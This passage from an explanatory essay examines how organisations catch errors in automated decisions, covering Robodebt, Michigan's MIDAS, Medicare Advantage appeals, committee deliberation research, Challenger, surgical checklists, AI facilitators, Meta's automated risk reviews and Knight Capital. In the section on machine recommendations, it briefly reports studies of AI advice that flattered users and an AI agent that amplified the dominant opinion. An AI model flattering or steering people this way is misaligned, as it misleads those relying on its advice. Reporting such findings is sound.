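If 1,000 people are wrongly refused, 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 920 wrong refusals stand. Even if every appeal succeeded, 900 would stand, because those people never appealed. A reviewer who caught 70% of the wrong refusals before they took effect would leave only 300. With an 80% success rate, appeals would match that only if 87.5% of the people wrongly refused appealed.

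An appeal is worth making only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of success, outweighs the time and money it takes. Someone with an even chance of recovering £200 has little reason to spend a day looking for documents. An organisation can therefore make many small mistakes and hear about very few of them.

The organisation will hear even less about false approvals, since people who receive money by mistake seldom appeal. In the running example, a program that catches 90% of harmful requests approves 20 harmful ones a month and refuses 196 sound ones. At the same appeal and success rates, managers would receive about 20 appeals against wrong refusals and grant about 16, but would hear nothing about the harmful approvals. Sometimes a third party has a reason to object, as when an employer disputes a former worker's claim for unemployment benefit. Otherwise the organisation has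 to look for false approvals itself, for instance by auditing a sample of approved requests.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to find false approvals, in this case benefits paid to people who had not declared all their earnings. The Department of Human Services had long compared people's declared incomes with tax records. According to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department claimed a debt, an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to provide more detailed payment records.

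Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, dropped those enquiries. The department instead told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so the person would appear to have failed to declare A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

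The person then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department used averages for people who didn't, so it could have expected to charge most people on that basis. By late January 2017, it had charged 99,404 people this way, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

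From September 2016, the department also sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone. These would have taken 43 years at the old pace, so the department could not have checked them all in the old way without far more staff. But the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money, so there was much less to gain from the remaining cases.

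The old process had protected people because an officer asked the employer for better information. Putting a person back into the process without that step would not have prevented the errors. The department had also tried a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied.

#### Warnings that did not reach the top

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said no new legislation would be needed and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal that month.

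The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services about averaging, and that a second had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission found too little admissible evidence to prosecute either official. It cleared four other people of corruption, including the minister who had presented the proposal for the budget along with 50 other proposals. The commission accepted that he had relied on official papers that did not mention the need for legislation. Cabinet approval was a weak safeguard because ministers depended on information from the people who wanted the scheme approved.

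The commission also blamed a rushed timetable, pressure on staff and the failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. Problems continued to go unreported after the launch. According to the commission's report, briefings to the minister in 2016 described the savings but not the staff's concerns. A whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

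Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. According to the Royal Commission, several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings. It did what the tribunal ordered for each person who had appealed and kept using averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. If the department had applied the rulings to similar cases, a few appeals could have corrected a very large number of debts.

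In August 2018, a draft opinion from outside solicitors also concluded that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion in debts.

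A class action led to further payments of about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. People again had to come forward, and under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), those who did not register by 6 March 2026 would receive nothing. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

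### Michigan's MIDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake with MIDAS, the program that charged people with fraud without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in one of the lawsuits, describes the process:

1. The program found a discrepancy between a person's benefit claim and an employer's records, and sent the person a questionnaire.
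2. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the program recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also said that the mistake was unintentional.
3. The agency demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

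The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected fraud or warn that not responding would count as proof of it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in an earlier opinion that the system failed to send some questionnaires and sent others to dormant online accounts.

A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review the program's recommendations. Even this check might have been weak, because the consultant also suggested requiring a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed with the program.

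Appealing on time did not always stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency charged Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It withdrew the charge and returned his money only after it reviewed his evidence that September. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the notices because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and decided in his favour.

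#### What the state found when it looked again

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed 62,784 cases from the previous two years in which nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed |
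|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program had opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

(The 93% that Crootof and colleagues cite came from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

These percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, but only 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

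Most of the people whose cases the agency reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud. The program was therefore wrong about fraud more often than about overpayment. The error was still serious because the fraud finding led to the penalty.

The 44% reversal rate does not show how well an independent human reviewer would have done because, according to the district court, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the program. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about half of the cases with staff involvement. The staff and the program had made the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers had. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged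 them over a year.

In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages over this treatment. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval 15 months later (Bridge Michigan, 2024). In a separate federal case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

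### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

Michigan could estimate how often it had been wrong because it reviewed the cases that nobody appealed. Most organisations know only the outcomes of appeals. One example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will cover it.

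*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials and left about 3.7 million in place. These figures cover both human and automated decisions.

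People choose which denials to appeal, so the appeals are not a random sample, and their outcomes don't establish that about 80% of all denials were wrong. The table shows two ways in which 1,000 denials could produce nearly the same figures, assuming that insurers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Few denials are wrong | Most denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that people appeal | 93 | 93 |
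| Correct denials that people appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 27 | 707 |

In the first case, doctors recognise most of the wrong denials and appeal them. In the second, most patients with valid claims give up, perhaps because they are too ill or their doctors are too busy. On the same assumption, KFF's figures are compatible with anywhere from about 9% to about 98% of denials being wrong.

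Some successful appeals may not show that the insurer made a mistake because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a necessary document. If a doctor leaves out a test result and sends it with the appeal, both the refusal and the later approval could be correct, but the patient still has to wait.

A low reversal rate may not be reassuring either, because decisions that nobody appeals can also be wrong. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges changed 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions on appeal, but the agency's own review reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judges' figure covers all kinds of decision.

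The differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. Kaiser had the lowest share of denials appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51%. If people appealed only their strongest cases, an insurer with few appeals should have a high reversal rate. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from those of other insurers.

KFF reports that members of Congress have proposed penalising insurers whose denials are reversed too often on appeal. Insurers could lower their reversal rate by making fewer wrong denials, but because they decide these appeals themselves, they could also lower it by rejecting more appeals. An independent review of a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, would give a better estimate of how many are wrong.

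### When checking afterwards is enough

Appeals can be a reasonable replacement for an earlier check if mistakes do little harm, people can easily contest them and the organisation corrects them quickly. Let L be the harm from a wrong decision that stands and D the harm from one that the organisation later reverses, including the wait and the effort of appealing. If the organisation relies on appeals, the total harm is

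W × [(1 − a × s) × L + a × s × D]

If it instead checks all N decisions first, at a cost of k each, and catches a share c of the wrong ones, the total cost is

N × k + W × (1 − c) × L

Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a check costs £10 and catches 70% of them. The formulas give these totals:

| Situation | Appeals only | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| £50 fee; 10% appeal and 80% succeed; D is £10 | £9,360 | £103,000 |
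| £5,000 debt; 10% appeal and 80% succeed; D is £1,000 | £936,000 | £400,000 |
| £5,000 debt; 90% appeal and 95% succeed; D is £300 | £196,300 | £400,000 |
| £5,000 loss that nobody can undo | £1,000,000 | £400,000 |

(This leaves out the cost of hearing appeals, and assumes that nobody appeals against the errors that survive a check.)

Checking every decision about the £50 fee would cost far more than the mistakes. But the organisation would keep the £100,000 it saved on checks, while the people it wrongly charged would bear the losses. It could easily afford to ask for little proof before refunding anyone who complained.

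Even for a £5,000 debt, appeals can work better than a prior check if nearly everyone with a good case contests it and the organisation collects nothing in the meantime. A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment can come close to meeting these conditions, because the customer learns of the block immediately and may be able to release the payment by answering a text message.

Robodebt met none of the conditions. The debts were often in the thousands of dollars, people struggled to contest them, and the scheme as a whole took years to correct. Some of the harm was also irreversible. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

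Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make appeals more effective. People would have a clear way to seek review, and the agency would normally have to stop collecting a debt while someone disputed it. The agency would also have to tell senior officials about tribunal rulings that raised significant legal issues, so that one person's appeal could lead to a correction for everyone in the same position. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard prior authorisation requests within 7 days instead of 14, so patients can appeal sooner.

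A simpler safeguard is to stop treating silence as an admission. If someone doesn't answer a letter about a discrepancy, the organisation can check with their employer before it claims any money, as Australian officers used to do. It will then find some of its mistakes even when the person never appeals.

None of this solves the problem of false approvals. KFF reports that prior authorisation for certain non-emergency ambulance journeys saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years. Some of the savings may have come from refusing or discouraging journeys that patients needed. But if Medicare had paid for unnecessary journeys without checking them first, patients and ambulance companies would have had little reason to appeal.

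## What is lost or gained when a committee stops meeting

Organisations often ask a committee to approve a large loan, a new product or a risky operation. Software can replace the committee's meetings by making the decision itself or by collecting each member's approval separately through an online form. Members still vote through the form, but a voting rule such as two out of three only counts their answers. It leaves out deliberation, the discussion in which members exchange information and objections before they decide.

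### A case that voting cannot solve

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes how a unanimous vote can be wrong even when the voters together have all the facts. Its example, with three people and eleven equally convincing facts, applies equally well to an approval step.

Suppose a finance manager, an engineer and a lawyer must decide whether to approve a new supplier. There are four reasons to approve and seven to refuse. All three know the four reasons to approve and one of the reasons to refuse. Each also knows two reasons to refuse that the others do not know. The finance manager, for instance, knows that the supplier has changed its bank details twice and filed its accounts late.

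| | Reasons to approve | Reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager knows | 4 | 3 |
| Engineer knows | 4 | 3 |
| Lawyer knows | 4 | 3 |
| All three know between them | 4 | 7 |

The finance manager, the engineer and the lawyer would each approve the supplier based on what they know individually, so it passes under any voting rule. If the finance manager shares both of the facts that only she knows, the engineer and the lawyer each have five reasons to refuse and four to approve, and the vote becomes 2 to 1 against. The finance manager still favours approval until she hears what the others know.

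A program that collects the three approvals would make the same mistake as the vote. A program that could read all three people's files would find seven reasons to refuse and get the answer right without a meeting. The meeting's value therefore depends partly on whether the members' private facts are written down where the program can find them.

### Why groups often fail to share what they know

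Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best option becomes clear only if group members pool what each of them knows. Stasser and Titus tested this with students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although their members could have put together the full picture and had been warned that their information might differ.

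Discussion even made matters worse in some groups. Where the information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known beforehand.

Chance explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, and m people know it, then

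probability that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If each member of a three-person committee independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. In a committee of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time, but a fact that only one member knows still comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

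Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which some of the relevant facts are known only to individual members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and discussed more of what everyone already knew, but did not necessarily bring out more private facts.

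According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about meetings of heart specialists, the same meta-analysis found that groups that communicated by computer did as well as those that met in person. An organisation might therefore lose little by replacing a meeting with a written discussion, as long as members read and answer one another's comments.

Sharing all the facts may not be enough for people to choose well. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant part of the information, then the record of a discussion that included all the facts. Participants still hardly ever found the best option. People tend to give less weight to facts that contradict a choice they have already made.

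#### How disagreement helps

A dissenter who is wrong can still improve a group's decision, because disagreement at the start can make the group examine the options more carefully. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites succeeded significantly more often, even when none of those favourites was the right one.

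Stasser and Titus had expected this too but did not find it. Their groups with conflicting information chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information all favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance. Their study had far fewer groups, and the seven that succeeded all included at least two people who preferred A from the start.

A committee with no natural dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out.

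### When a meeting hears the objection and approves anyway

Some committees, including many software change boards, approve almost everything, and even a committee that hears a serious objection may overrule it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the rings had let through more hot gas on that flight than on any other.

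NASA managers on the conference call challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, over the objections of engineers who had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

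The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' recommendation. The engineers raised their objection in one meeting, and it went no further. The next level of approval had the same problem as the committee in the supplier example.

#### How repeated approvals made a fault seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went further back in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design had assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. In 1981, engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and a second ring as backup, and approved the next launch. Similar damage on later flights fell within the range they had already accepted. When they found worse damage, they analysed that too and widened the range.

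Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each approval became part of the evidence for the next, so by 1986 the engineers had to argue against a risk they had accepted many times. In 1985 NASA had also imposed a formal launch constraint because of the rings, but then waived it for every later flight.

Past successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of failing, there would be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row.

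Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's procedures, which required firmer numbers than the engineers had about cold weather. She rejected the popular explanation that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought she gave too little weight to the managers' power over the engineers. Vaughan's and Perrow's explanations both fit the private discussion at Thiokol, where the managers decided what counted as sufficient evidence and who could vote on it.

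A program could have done better or worse than NASA's launch meetings. A fixed rule against launching below 53°F would have stopped the Challenger launch, if nobody had been able to waive it. But a program trained on NASA's past approvals would have learned to accept damaged O-rings.

### A required step and a real conversation

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is partly a way of getting people to share information that only some of them have. Staff pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm facts such as the patient's identity. They also introduce themselves, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each mention any problems they expect.

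*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and serious complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reported much smaller improvements. Ontario had told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. At 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period, the adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% in the three months before adoption to 0.65% in the three months after, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error allowed for anything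 from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have reduced deaths somewhat, but it did not halve them.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff completed the form without having the conversation. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but those reports did not show whether anyone had stopped to talk. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it. At the eight hospitals in the first study, local teams trained staff and encouraged them to use the checklist properly.

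The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, staff knew researchers were observing them, and the hospitals might have been improving anyway. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, so there was less room for improvement. The two studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because neither randomly assigned some teams to have a real discussion and others only to fill in the form.

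Software can easily make staff complete the form. A hospital's computer could keep the record of an operation locked until somebody had ticked every box, and the compliance rate would reach 100%. That might catch a forgotten antibiotic, but it would not make a nurse more willing to tell a surgeon that something looks wrong.

### How a machine's recommendation changes the discussion

A committee may keep meeting but start with a program's recommendation. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received an algorithm's advice early made better predictions than those that received it late, because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into working out together what affected the outcome. When the second experiment used a poor algorithm, adopting the advice more readily and putting less effort into reasoning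 together made the early-advice teams perform worse.

Showing committee members a good program's recommendation before they discuss a case will probably improve today's decisions. But if the organisation wants them to catch the program's mistakes, they should discuss the case first.

People who consult AI separately before a meeting may also arrive with less to disagree about. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Some of this was an improvement, since the advice reduced errors on questions with a right answer. But given Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' findings on disagreement, a group whose members have all asked the same AI might discuss a shared mistake less thoroughly.

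An AI that takes part in a discussion can strengthen the opinion that is already dominant. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people talked with an AI agent that tried to persuade them through gentle agreement and negotiation. This inflated the dominant opinion, and people with flexible views had to follow the agent's contributions while trying not to feel outnumbered. Talking before the agent joined allowed the pairs to bring up their own ideas.

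Disagreement among several AI advisers is only a partial remedy. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals received advice from panels of three or five AIs. They relied less on the majority's advice when one panel member dissented, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate. The majority was sometimes right, and on two of the three tasks people did better when the panel agreed.

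#### Where a dissenter can object

Ending the meeting removes the easiest opportunity to object. In a meeting, an engineer who feels uneasy about a request can ask a question without formally opposing anything. An online form may offer only "approve" and "reject", and a person with a vague worry may not want to block a colleague's project alone. Colleagues then don't hear about the worry, so they can't add the fact that would make it a good reason to refuse.

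Software can also protect dissenters better than a meeting does. With a required comment box that went to the final decision-maker, NASA's senior officials would have seen what Thiokol's engineers thought. Meetings often leave only brief minutes, and junior staff may say nothing when a senior person has already spoken.

Researchers have tried using AI to help those junior staff. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups made two business decisions without AI, with an AI that raised its own counterarguments, or with an AI that passed on the minority member's messages. The AI's own counterarguments made minority members feel less isolated and more satisfied. Passing on their messages increased participation but made them less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up.

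The majority tended to discount what the AI wrote because it did not come from a person. A junior who objected through the AI could therefore see the group ignore the objection without knowing who had raised it. In a related paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), juniors said that even the AI's own counterarguments could leave less room for their concerns if they went unanswered. An organisation that uses such a tool should probably require the group to answer each objection before deciding.

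### When AI helps a group share information

Two large experiments used AI as a facilitator, whose role is to guide a discussion without taking a side. In both, the AI had access only to what people wrote in the chat, not to the facts about the options.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message asking everyone to share information, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI wrote every 90 seconds, often asking a quiet member by name what they knew. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups with no help. The human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without special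 training, made no significant difference.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 31% of groups without help and 23% of groups with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of the groups without help had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city by counting the points for and against each one. Their main problem was how they used the facts, as it had been for the people who read a complete discussion in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

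*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. The AI facilitator could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging agreement. A second AI scored how useful each of these would be at that moment, and the facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in the other. Each version raised the number of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate from 15 out of 46 to 26 out of 46.

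| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' information at the start | Favoured the same wrong city | Favoured different candidates |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when asked | When a second AI judged it useful |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| What counted as success | A majority chose the best option | All members chose the best option |
| Success without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
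| Success with the AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The groups' starting positions may explain much of the difference. Córdova and colleagues' groups began with the kind of disagreement that helped in the 2006 experiment, and one member's information should have pointed to the right candidate. They could also compare candidates by a clear rule, counting the "exceptional" ratings. Alsobay and colleagues' groups had to overcome a shared first impression and decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. The newer AI and its devil's advocate role could also have helped, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

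Some of the gain may have come from the AI getting groups to agree rather than helping them find the answer. Groups with either version of the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group with even one holdout counted as a failure. Only the version that wrote to the whole group significantly increased the number of private facts people shared about the right candidate. In an approval committee, the same push towards agreement could do harm if the holdout is the person who noticed the problem.

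An AI can contribute more to a team when it has all the relevant information. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a hidden profile task, in which relevant information is split among team members. Teams whose AI had all the information made more accurate decisions than teams without AI. Teams whose AI had only part of it did no better than teams without AI, partly because they mistrusted the AI and used its information badly.

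All of these experiments involved temporary groups, and most used tasks with a known right answer. A standing committee may share information more easily because its members know who is likely to know what. But it may also have a chair whom nobody wants to contradict.

#### When a discussion is worth its cost

Many decisions do not need a committee. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals who used AI to develop product ideas did as well as teams of two without it. This suggests AI can replace some of what colleagues contribute, although producing a good idea is a different task from spotting a reason to reject one.

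Six people who discuss a request for ten minutes use an hour of staff time. If that hour costs £60, the discussion pays for itself when

chance that it stops a harmful request which separate votes would approve × loss avoided > £60

The discussion has to change the outcome in this way for about 0.12% of requests if the possible loss is £50,000, and for 12% if it is £500. These figures leave out the cost of delay and of sound requests that discussion leads the group to refuse. Committees could let a program handle small, well-documented requests and use the time for large ones that involve several kinds of expertise.

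### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned this kind of division for the checks it makes before changing its products. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that, according to internal documents, up to 90% of the company's privacy and other risk assessments could be automated. heise online's *Internal documents* says that Meta announced the change to staff in March and began introducing it in April and May.

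OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) describes a new process in which a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* quotes the company's statement that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that products in the European Union would keep a separate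 review process.

Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* reports that current and former staff warned AI could miss serious risks that a human team would have found. A former employee objected that "engineers are not privacy experts", and a former executive said the change was creating higher risks.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta and that people remained in control of the assessments. Both accounts could be partly true if people write the rules and software applies them to each product. Meta's staff would then have decided in advance which risks matter, but nobody would discuss most products individually.

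A questionnaire can be better than a meeting at collecting facts the company knows it needs, because every team answers the same questions, including teams whose members would have kept quiet in a meeting. It works less well for risks that people can see only when they combine what they know. An engineer may know that a feature suggests new contacts based on location, and a child safety specialist may know how adults have misused such suggestions. If no question connects these facts, neither person has a reason to raise the problem.

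The process also relies on information from people who want to launch the product, as the consumer-loan bank relied on figures from officers who wanted to lend. Teams could learn which answers lead to extra requirements. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds that privacy teams might lose the authority to delay launches, which would give a specialist who spotted a problem less power to act on it.

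In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews. None of these reports includes the share of problems caught by the old reviews or the new process, and the old reviews may also have missed a good deal. Meta could measure the difference by having specialists discuss a random sample of products that had received instant decisions, without first seeing the program's conclusions.

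## Delay, slack and high-reliability practice

Meta could not launch a product while its specialists were reviewing it. Such a delay can prevent harm even when the review finds nothing. During the wait, an engineer may remember a similar feature that went wrong or, if a payment is on hold, a supplier may ring to say that it never changed its bank details.

A slow process gives people time to notice and stop a mistake. It also limits how many mistakes are under way at once. Suppose a wrong entry in a price list makes a company overpay every invoice by £50, and nobody notices for four hours. A clerk who pays 10 invoices an hour will overpay by £2,000 in that time, while a program that pays 1,000 an hour will overpay by £200,000. The clerk's slowness limits the loss, although nobody intended it as a safeguard.

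### What each minute costs

The loss from an error that keeps repeating is

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop)

The program in the example loses about £833 a minute, or £200,000 in 240 minutes. An organisation that makes a process 100 times faster has to notice and stop errors 100 times faster to keep its losses the same.

If approved payments wait before they leave the bank and staff can still cancel them, a wait of w minutes reduces the loss to

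loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop − w)

or to nothing if w is longer than the other two combined. A one-day wait would make the four-hour mistake harmless, provided that something reveals it before the money goes out. If the first sign of trouble is a call from a supplier who has received too much, the wait only postpones the loss by a day.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software error that ran for about 45 minutes cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the loss happened.

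Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the original. In 2003 the firm stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades but did not test whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was full. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had previously turned Power Peg on.

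A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this did not expose the mistake because the trading programme that needed the code did not start until 1 August.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to fix the problem cheaply.

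When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customer orders had been filled. To fill 212 small customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but the positions may not have grown evenly, and the final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it closed them.

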